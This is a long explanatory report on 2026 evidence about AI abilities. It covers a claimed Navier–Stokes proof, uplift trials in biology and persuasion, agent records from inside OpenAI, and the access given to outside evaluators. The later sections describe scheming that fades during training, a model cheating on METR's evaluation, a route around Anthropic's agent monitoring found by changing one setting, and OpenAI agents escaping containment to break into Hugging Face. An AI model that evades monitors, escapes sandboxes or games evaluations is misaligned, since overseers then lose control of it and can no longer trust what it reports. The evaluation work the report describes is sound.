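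OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down. The proof describes a spinning vortex that becomes narrower and faster while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. Versions C and D of the official problem, which require a proof of breakdown, allow such a force, so this would be a full solution under the prize rules. The proof leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

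The system was an unreleased model running as many cooperating agents, and OpenAI's staff guided it a good deal. They assigned separate groups of agents to all four versions of the problem, the other open Millennium problems and some easier questions. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved one of the easier questions, on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to share useful ideas between groups.

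The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached its solution 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens generated for all the problems. OpenAI stopped much of the work on the other Millennium problems early, so readers can't tell from OpenAI's account how hard those problems are for the model.

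Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Lean confirmed the proof and that OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars. The written version is 166 pages long, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it yet, "certainly not on the human side". The Lean check makes a logical error unlikely. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs slightly from the official problem, which mathematicians can settle without following the whole proof. Understanding why the proof works, and whether its methods apply elsewhere, will take longer.

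### Who deserves credit for the idea

OpenAI began its project on 1 September, the day its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had been working on the same family of equations using Anthropic's models. According to Scientific American, on 15 August they had proved that the Euler equations break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and had checked the proof in Lean.

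They had built on earlier work. Quanta Magazine traces serious claims of a breakdown in the Euler equations to Thomas Hou and Guo Luo in 2013. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa then developed the approach that relies on a smooth outside force. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else pursuing this approach, so he became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's solution also used a force. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that he and Alpöge alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas.

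OpenAI denies this. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it acknowledges that the pair were first with a result on the Euler equations with a force. OpenAI's own result is on the Euler equations without a force. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had heard about the pair's work and wanted to see whether its own model could do the same.

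The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The official problem already includes versions with a force, so OpenAI's agents could have tried them without a tip. But OpenAI says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider worry of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI offered to show the two mathematicians its prompts, which could reveal what its staff told the agents but not what the model had learned during training.

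Even if no data leaked, the rumour helped OpenAI decide where to spend millions of dollars, because it suggested that a famous problem might now be solvable. In a cleaner test of whether a model can make discoveries, researchers would choose the problem and set the budget before anyone had heard of a solution, as Epoch did with its 68 conjectures.

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how credit had already been an issue with the August results. More than 8,000 mathematicians then signed a statement criticising OpenAI for rushing out the Navier–Stokes announcement without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the dispute led mathematicians to form an independent advisory group, which published recommendations for AI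 companies on 29 September.

### The 722 manuscripts

A week later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It estimated that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had consulted the advisory group about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The best supported are those on Bloom's list with Lean proofs, because he had chosen the problems in advance and Epoch counts them as solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists two much bolder claims, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a central problem in theoretical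 computer science, and a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had confirmed neither proof when the papers were released.

Errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Retraction Watch reports that it also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while a later Infobae report credits outside experts. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it came from one day of checking and will probably rise. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that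 Lean has not checked, which make up more than half of the total.

Many of the manuscripts are also hard to use. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he read did better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked results first, so that mathematicians could start by considering what the results meant and whether they were important, instead of hunting for mistakes.

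OpenAI did report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Dividing the 372 groups of results by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a reliable success rate, because a group can cover several problems, some results are only partial solutions, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to release the list of failures too, so that outsiders can see which kinds of problem the model fails to solve and try the same ones with other systems.

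Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed many of the questions itself, because they seem too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. Posing good questions is a valuable part of research that Epoch's benchmark doesn't test. But if the model chose its own problems, it may have picked many of the 4,000 because they looked solvable, and its success rate would be a poor guide to how it would do on problems that other people care about.

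## Trials with people and records from real work

Levent Alpöge, a professional mathematician, reportedly found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in an evening with Claude. A beginner with the same model would probably not have known what to ask. Benchmarks and unsolved problems show what a model can do under good conditions, but in ordinary use the result also depends on the user.

A randomised trial measures how well people work with a model. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without one, then compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a clear difference between them is probably due to the model. Researchers call this difference uplift. Uplift is lower when people use a good model badly, such as by asking vague questions, trusting wrong answers or forgetting to ask at all. These mistakes can't affect a benchmark score,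 because an expert has written the question and a program or examiner marks the model's answer.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, models outperformed experts on some written biology tests, which raised the worry that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helped novices do laboratory work.

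The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain the result.

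Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks.

With only nine completions in total, this is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They badly underestimated how hard the work was, since 27% would have meant about 21 completions in the model group. But the trial can't rule out their predicted ratio of 2.25, which falls inside the interval.

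More people finished the cell-growing task, so its result is more informative. About 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. This second comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to keep attending. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so another trial needs to confirm the result.

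How much the models helped depended on the task. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models requested materials sooner than people without them but were no more likely to request the right ones. An experienced biologist would probably have caught some of these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

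Poor use of the models may also have limited the benefit. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture. Yet those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped. The trial can't separate gaps in the models' knowledge from novices' failure to draw on what the models knew. An expert could help separate the two by putting the same DNA problems to the same models.

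During the trial, people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so the tasks were easier than the real process. It also banned outside help and study between sessions, both of which a determined person could use.

### Persuasion by AI and by experts

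In a typed conversation, a model can do the whole job itself, so a user's lack of skill can't limit the result as it could in the laboratory, where the model could only advise the person doing the work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), from AISI and Oxford, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament.

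The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts. Human baselines are often weak because people have little time to prepare and little reason to try. These experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise live for hours, and they could win £1,000 bonuses.

In a follow-up, the experts also got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still beat the coached experts. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to human reply speed and message length, which suggests that its advantage came largely from producing more information faster.

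The slowed-down comparison is fairer for judging who argues better, but the full-speed one better indicates what a political campaign could achieve, because a campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down. Neither covers face-to-face persuasion, where a canvasser can also use tone of voice and a local connection.

Medicine needs more evidence of this kind. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. Exam questions come with the relevant facts already selected, but in practice a patient may not know which symptoms to mention and a doctor has to work out what to ask. HealthBench's conversations are closer to practice, but the test doesn't measure whether patients or doctors make better decisions with a model than without one.

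### OpenAI's records of its own research

Workplace records cover real tasks rather than ones invented for a test. However, workers choose which tasks to give the model, and there is usually no comparison group.

In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) described how well coding agents did on tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out sessions with an uncertain outcome. A November update, also called *Research acceleration*, reported that the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

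Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories that may overlap with the narrower ones.

| Type of work | Unaided success |
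|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose researchers first give agents one monitoring task for every three coding tasks of the hardest kind, and later give them equal numbers of each. The average success rate would rise from about 39% to 52% even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported gain. The reported gain could also understate the agents' improvement, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

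An agent that can't finish a task alone may still save time. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The unaided rates exclude this assisted work, as well as any work researchers never thought worth delegating.

OpenAI's staff value the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports an internal poll that asked researchers to choose between the latest internal model and a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Of the 28 who answered, 27 preferred the latest model. In a larger survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. That trade was hypothetical, and respondents to both surveys work for the company that sells the agents.

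The same staff were less impressed by the agents' judgement. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with the November report, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Those working on later training and on safety still credited people with every main idea. These accounts rely on memory, and people may remember their own contributions better than a tool's. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas for long.

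### Six days on an unpublished research question

Most tasks in OpenAI's records last a few hours and come from someone who has already decided what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the wider job of answering a whole research question. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Those researchers had spent months on the same questions and could grade the agents' results in detail.

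For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and open web access. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

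The logs help explain this. Both agents proposed directions close to the ones the human researchers had taken, then ruled them out using small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also asked AI reviewers for comments on dozens of drafts. Those reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

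Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software to check whether the first scaffold had caused the result. The result was similar.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far from borderline, so even a large bias probably wouldn't change the verdict. The study also had no human comparison with the same time limit. A good researcher new to the topic might not produce an acceptable paper in six days either, but would probably notice that half the budget was left.

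### More code and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a firm that introduced a "2x mandate". The study counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before adding them to a program. As the share written by AI grew to about 90%, the number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

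The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the figures all start from the same period, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were later 310, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. People would still have been reviewing more code than before.

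Pull requests written by AI were as likely to be accepted as others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This is weaker evidence of quality than it would have been in 2024, because the company was also sending more changes through AI review and automatic approval. When people reviewed AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments, and the changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

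Because the company did not assign AI tools by chance, the study can't show how much of the extra output the tools caused. The mandate itself may have led developers to submit more changes. A count of code changes also doesn't show whether customers got better software. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who also worked on the Kirgis study, observes that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. He thinks they release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is still unclear.

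### Do real tasks refute the benchmark trends?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks records like OpenAI's show that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares agents' 80% time horizons at work (the 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI mentioned earlier) with those predicted from benchmarks. His predictions use a rule of thumb that links METR's time horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The 80% horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in the index.

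The predicted horizons are roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was more than 100 times too high. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these forecasts implied. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools, so he wasn't using the lowest number available.

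Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to each project. If people who knew the project were the full ten times faster, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. The 33-fold figure also comes from comparing a measurement with an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

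The two sources also define success differently. METR's tasks are tidy, whereas an agent at OpenAI may get a vague request from a busy researcher, and needing help counts against it. Real work often involves vague requests, so this difference supports Naam's view that benchmarks overstate how much agents can do alone. METR may still have measured its own tasks well, and Naam accepts that the charts may be "narrowly correct".

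All the workplace data come from the companies themselves. Outsiders can't read the sessions or check the classifier's judgements, and OpenAI changed its method between September and November. OpenAI has a commercial reason to make its agents look good, so an unflattering figure is somewhat more believable. But it also has a reason to reassure people that humans remain in charge of its research, and an unflattering figure could help it do that.

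OpenAI's published rates provide a rough check on Naam's claim about slow growth. The results below come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two bands of task length, treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
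| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% values are much less certain because they are far shorter than the tasks in the data, and their match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, the pattern would explain why people disagree about the same records. Agents now complete many more long tasks than in March, but they still fail too many short ones for anyone to leave them unchecked. Marcus made a similar complaint about METR's 50% horizons in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

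Some evidence points to faster progress despite this unreliability. A few weeks before Naam's post, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled as a sign that AI might soon run its own development. Both findings could be true, because researchers can work faster even with agents that need frequent correction. Narayanan warns against inferring from this an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster, because delegating tasks is several steps short of automating a whole process. In September, Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the effect of AI on its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

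The workplace records are good evidence that a nine-hour horizon does not mean an agent can take over nine hours of someone's job. They are much weaker evidence that progress has slowed, or that the benchmark trend puts models in the wrong order. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the difference between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. Researchers are trying to measure that difference more directly, for example by having AI managers run a real café and a real shop, where they must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

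### Why trials date quickly

Developers keep releasing models during the months a careful trial takes. Participants in the biology trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available at session 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, with a time horizon on software tasks about six times o3's. Software skill is only a rough guide to usefulness in a laboratory, but newer models may well make fewer of the DNA errors that hindered participants.

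The participants change too. Novices in 2026 have probably had more practice with chatbots than those in the trial, and may ask better questions. It is also harder to maintain a control group that doesn't use AI. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI tools during the study. At a company where AI writes 90% of the code changes, few developers would want to work without it for two months, and those who agreed might not be typical.

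Some findings should last longer. The 6.6% success rate without a model is still useful evidence of how hard the work is for beginners, and the record of where people got stuck will help in designing later trials. A new trial would need its own control group, since its recruits might be more or less able than those of 2025. Kirgis and colleagues call their method shadow evaluations, and it is easier to repeat because each unpublished paper provides a new question. They planned to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 next, but Fable 5.1 was already out by early September.

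Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do. A repeat of the trial would also soon be out of date. If a trial of GPT-6 Astra began at the model's release in September 2026 and took as long as theirs, the results would appear in late April 2027. The leading models' time horizon would have roughly quadrupled by then if it kept doubling every four months.

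## The access and time outside testers get

The biology trial used already released models. Testing a model before release requires the developer's permission, and the developer usually decides what outsiders may see and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes separate limits on access to the model, information about it, and time.

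A generous limit in one of these areas rarely makes up for a strict one in another. A tester with only a week can't study thousands of pages of internal reports. A complete description of the training data may still not reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Any of these limits can cause a false negative, where a tester misses a dangerous ability. They can also cause false positives, because a tester who can't repeat a surprising result may report an ability the model doesn't have.

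### What each kind of access allows

Some testers get no access before release and have to use the finished product. Its safety filters can hide what the model can do, and usage limits may stop testers from running it enough times to get a reliable result. Anything dangerous they find is already available to the public.

With black-box access, testers send prompts to the model and read its answers. They may also get its raw chain of thought, checkpoints (versions saved during training) or a "helpful-only" version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. These extras allow proper tests of dangerous abilities, because an ordinary model may refuse to explain how to grow a virus even if it knows, and testers could mistake the refusal for ignorance. METR had such extras for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still counts as black-box access in this scheme.

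Sampling answers is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 requests, there is about a 90% chance that it won't misbehave in 1,000 test requests. If customers sent it a million requests a day, it would misbehave about 100 times. Backdoors are even harder to find because testers would have to guess the trigger.

Grey-box access shows testers some of the model's internals or lets them adjust it. For example, they may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each token. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. A tester who samples 100 answers can estimate that rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and needs about 4,900 answers to reduce the error to 0.2. With log-probabilities, the tester can read the 2% directly. Log-probabilities help less with a reasoning model, because the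 probability of its answer depends on the chain of thought before it, so the tester still has to sample many chains of thought.

Fine-tuning a model on the tester's own data also counts as grey-box access. It makes testers less likely to miss a capability the model has, as the experiments with password-locked models showed. If a developer lets customers fine-tune a model, testing it this way also shows what customers could do with it.

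White-box access gives testers full use of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output). Testers can train a simple program, called a probe, to look for patterns in the activations that accompany lying. They can also alter the activations directly instead of searching for a prompt that has the same effect. These methods reduce the risk of missing hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance, though probes can make mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose internals anyone can study. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

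They combine model access, information and time into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with a helpful-only version and raw chain of thought | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling | Adds activations, gradients and custom training objectives |
| Information | The model's standing instructions, topics covered in training, safeguards, brief statements about internal results | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | Adds full internal reports, test transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
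| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Errors it makes less likely | Mistaking a refusal for inability | Missing abilities that prompts don't bring out; relying on noisy results | Missing hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the results |

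A company can mix the levels, for instance by allowing fine-tuning but disclosing little about training. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could already offer AL2 without much risk.

### What information adds

A tester who knows what a model was trained on has a better idea of which abilities to look for. Knowing the model's standing instructions also helps, since the model may fail to answer a dangerous question only because those instructions forbid it.

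The developer's own test results are probably the most useful information, but companies can share them in different ways. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Full transcripts would have let METR check the quality of OpenAI's tests, including whether low scores reflected the model's limits or a weak attempt to bring out its abilities. But transcripts can contain hazardous details, such as information about particular pathogens, so a developer may have good reason to remove parts of them.

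### Days instead of weeks

With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly run tests they already have, using basic prompts and public benchmarks. They can find obvious problems this way, but they usually have to leave out new tests designed for the particular model, custom scaffolds, and reruns of tests that failed for technical reasons. These are serious omissions, because the earlier elicitation experiments showed that a better scaffold or a repaired tool can change a result completely.

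A tester with one week would struggle to finish even METR's routine measurement of a time horizon, let alone investigate anything unexpected.

Giving testers more time before release often means they test an earlier version of the model, because developers keep training and adjusting it. The versions can differ a lot. The released o3, for example, scored lower than an earlier version. It would be worse for safety if the released model were stronger, because testers could have cleared only the weaker version. Repeating a few important tests on the final version would help, if the developer leaves time for it.

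Early checkpoints can also contain evidence that later disappears. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models. Apollo found that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its users didn't choose, can increase during training and then stop being visible. A tester who saw only the final model might miss them. Developers can provide checkpoints fairly cheaply through the same kind of interface that customers use, and outsiders can test them while training continues, so this need not delay a release.

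### The documented cases

Evaluators and developers describe access inconsistently, which makes cases hard to compare. The table gives the timing, version and main limits for some of the clearer cases.

| What outsiders examined | Evaluator | Timing | Version and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | US AISI and UK AISI | Before its December 2024 release | An early version | Far less spent per task than a human expert would cost |
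| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week, 2025 | Black-box, before release | Apollo was concerned that evaluation awareness might explain the low rates of deception |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | June 2026 | Final model, "railfree" version and raw chain of thought | Cheating prevented a robust measurement |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | METR | Three weeks, March 2026 | One person on site, testing internal systems | Covered only some of the monitoring |
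| OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation | Six days on site, July and August 2026 | Transcripts and records of the agents' messages | No way to query the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data |

Charnock and colleagues give the testing time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less than a week in one place and one week in another, so the figure is approximate. They report one week for Claude Sonnet 4. A week is about a quarter of the 20 business days in AL1, so the tests of both models were too short to meet even this lowest access level.

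In the 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI cases, METR and Redwood examined from the inside how the companies ran and supervised their models. Outsiders can't learn this by sending prompts to a model.

At Anthropic, one METR staff member tried to get past the systems that monitor the company's AI agents for harmful behaviour. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from outside Claude Code, so the monitoring systems didn't check it. Another bug left helper agents unmonitored. METR noted that the first flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for the value of inside access, since even white-box access to Claude would probably not have revealed a faulty setting in the software around it.

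The OpenAI investigation was harder to do well in the time available. During internal testing in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyze. Reading one entry a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 42 days to finish the entries alone. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They had planned two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions about the data and address weaknesses in early drafts of their report.

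### Why developers limit access

Developers have real security concerns. A dishonest tester, or someone who stole a tester's login, could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. A list of prompts that defeat a company's filters would also be useful to attackers. Developers worry about trade secrets too, because researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. An evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

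Outside tests also take up staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, supervise the work and answer questions, often just before a release, when they are busiest. A long test can delay the release.

Companies may also fear what a tester will find. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that invites evaluators risks creating similar documents that could be used against it, while a competitor that refuses avoids that risk.

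In American patent cases, experts can inspect a company's secret source code on secured computers without taking copies, and the company logs every inspection. AI developers could similarly let evaluators run white-box tests on the developers' own servers, so the model never leaves them. They could also use temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, and bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a period. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save staff time. Secure enclaves, which use protected hardware to let people compute on data without seeing it, are less practical for now because all parties have to be online at once and large computations are slow.

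These remedies address the security objections to AL2 fairly well. Developers have offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities in some earlier arrangements, so it is hard to argue that no outsider could safely have them. White-box access warrants more caution because it could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

Developers' fear of bad findings is harder to remove, because outside testers are there to find problems. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers will largely have to accept this risk. They mention the option of an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. That would make developers more willing to take part, but it would also let them publish favourable reviews and withhold the rest.

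### What the standards require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. It is most specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies can meet the access standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

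This matching is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they admit that others could read the Code differently. For monitoring after release, the Code explicitly requires companies to give evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. That seems reasonable, but a company could dispute it. The term "best practice" is also weak because it refers to methods that model providers already accept. If most providers give outsiders little access, a company can more easily defend doing the same.

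AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which sensibly ties access to the question under test. Someone checking whether a filter blocks obvious requests may need only black-box access, while someone looking for deliberate underperformance may need the model's activations. AEF-1 also recommends sharing standing instructions, information about training, known weaknesses and earlier internal results where relevant, and letting testers fine-tune the model if customers can. But it doesn't set out which methods each type of test needs, so testers and developers still have to negotiate.

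Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object that developers control these negotiations. They want evaluators to write down what they need before testing begins. An outside body would check that the request is proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disagreements. If the information still doesn't arrive, the evaluator should be able to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would discourage stalling, because developers could no longer get a clean result by withholding evidence.

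They also point out that much of the relevant information lies outside the AI companies. A developer can explain how it trained a model, but an employer using that model to screen job applicants knows more about how it affects them. Auditors can have trouble getting such information. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, for example, relied on an outside software supplier for data about its automated system and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records.

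Access levels describe what a tester receives. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can have in an audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think anyone can do that yet.

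### METR inside Anthropic

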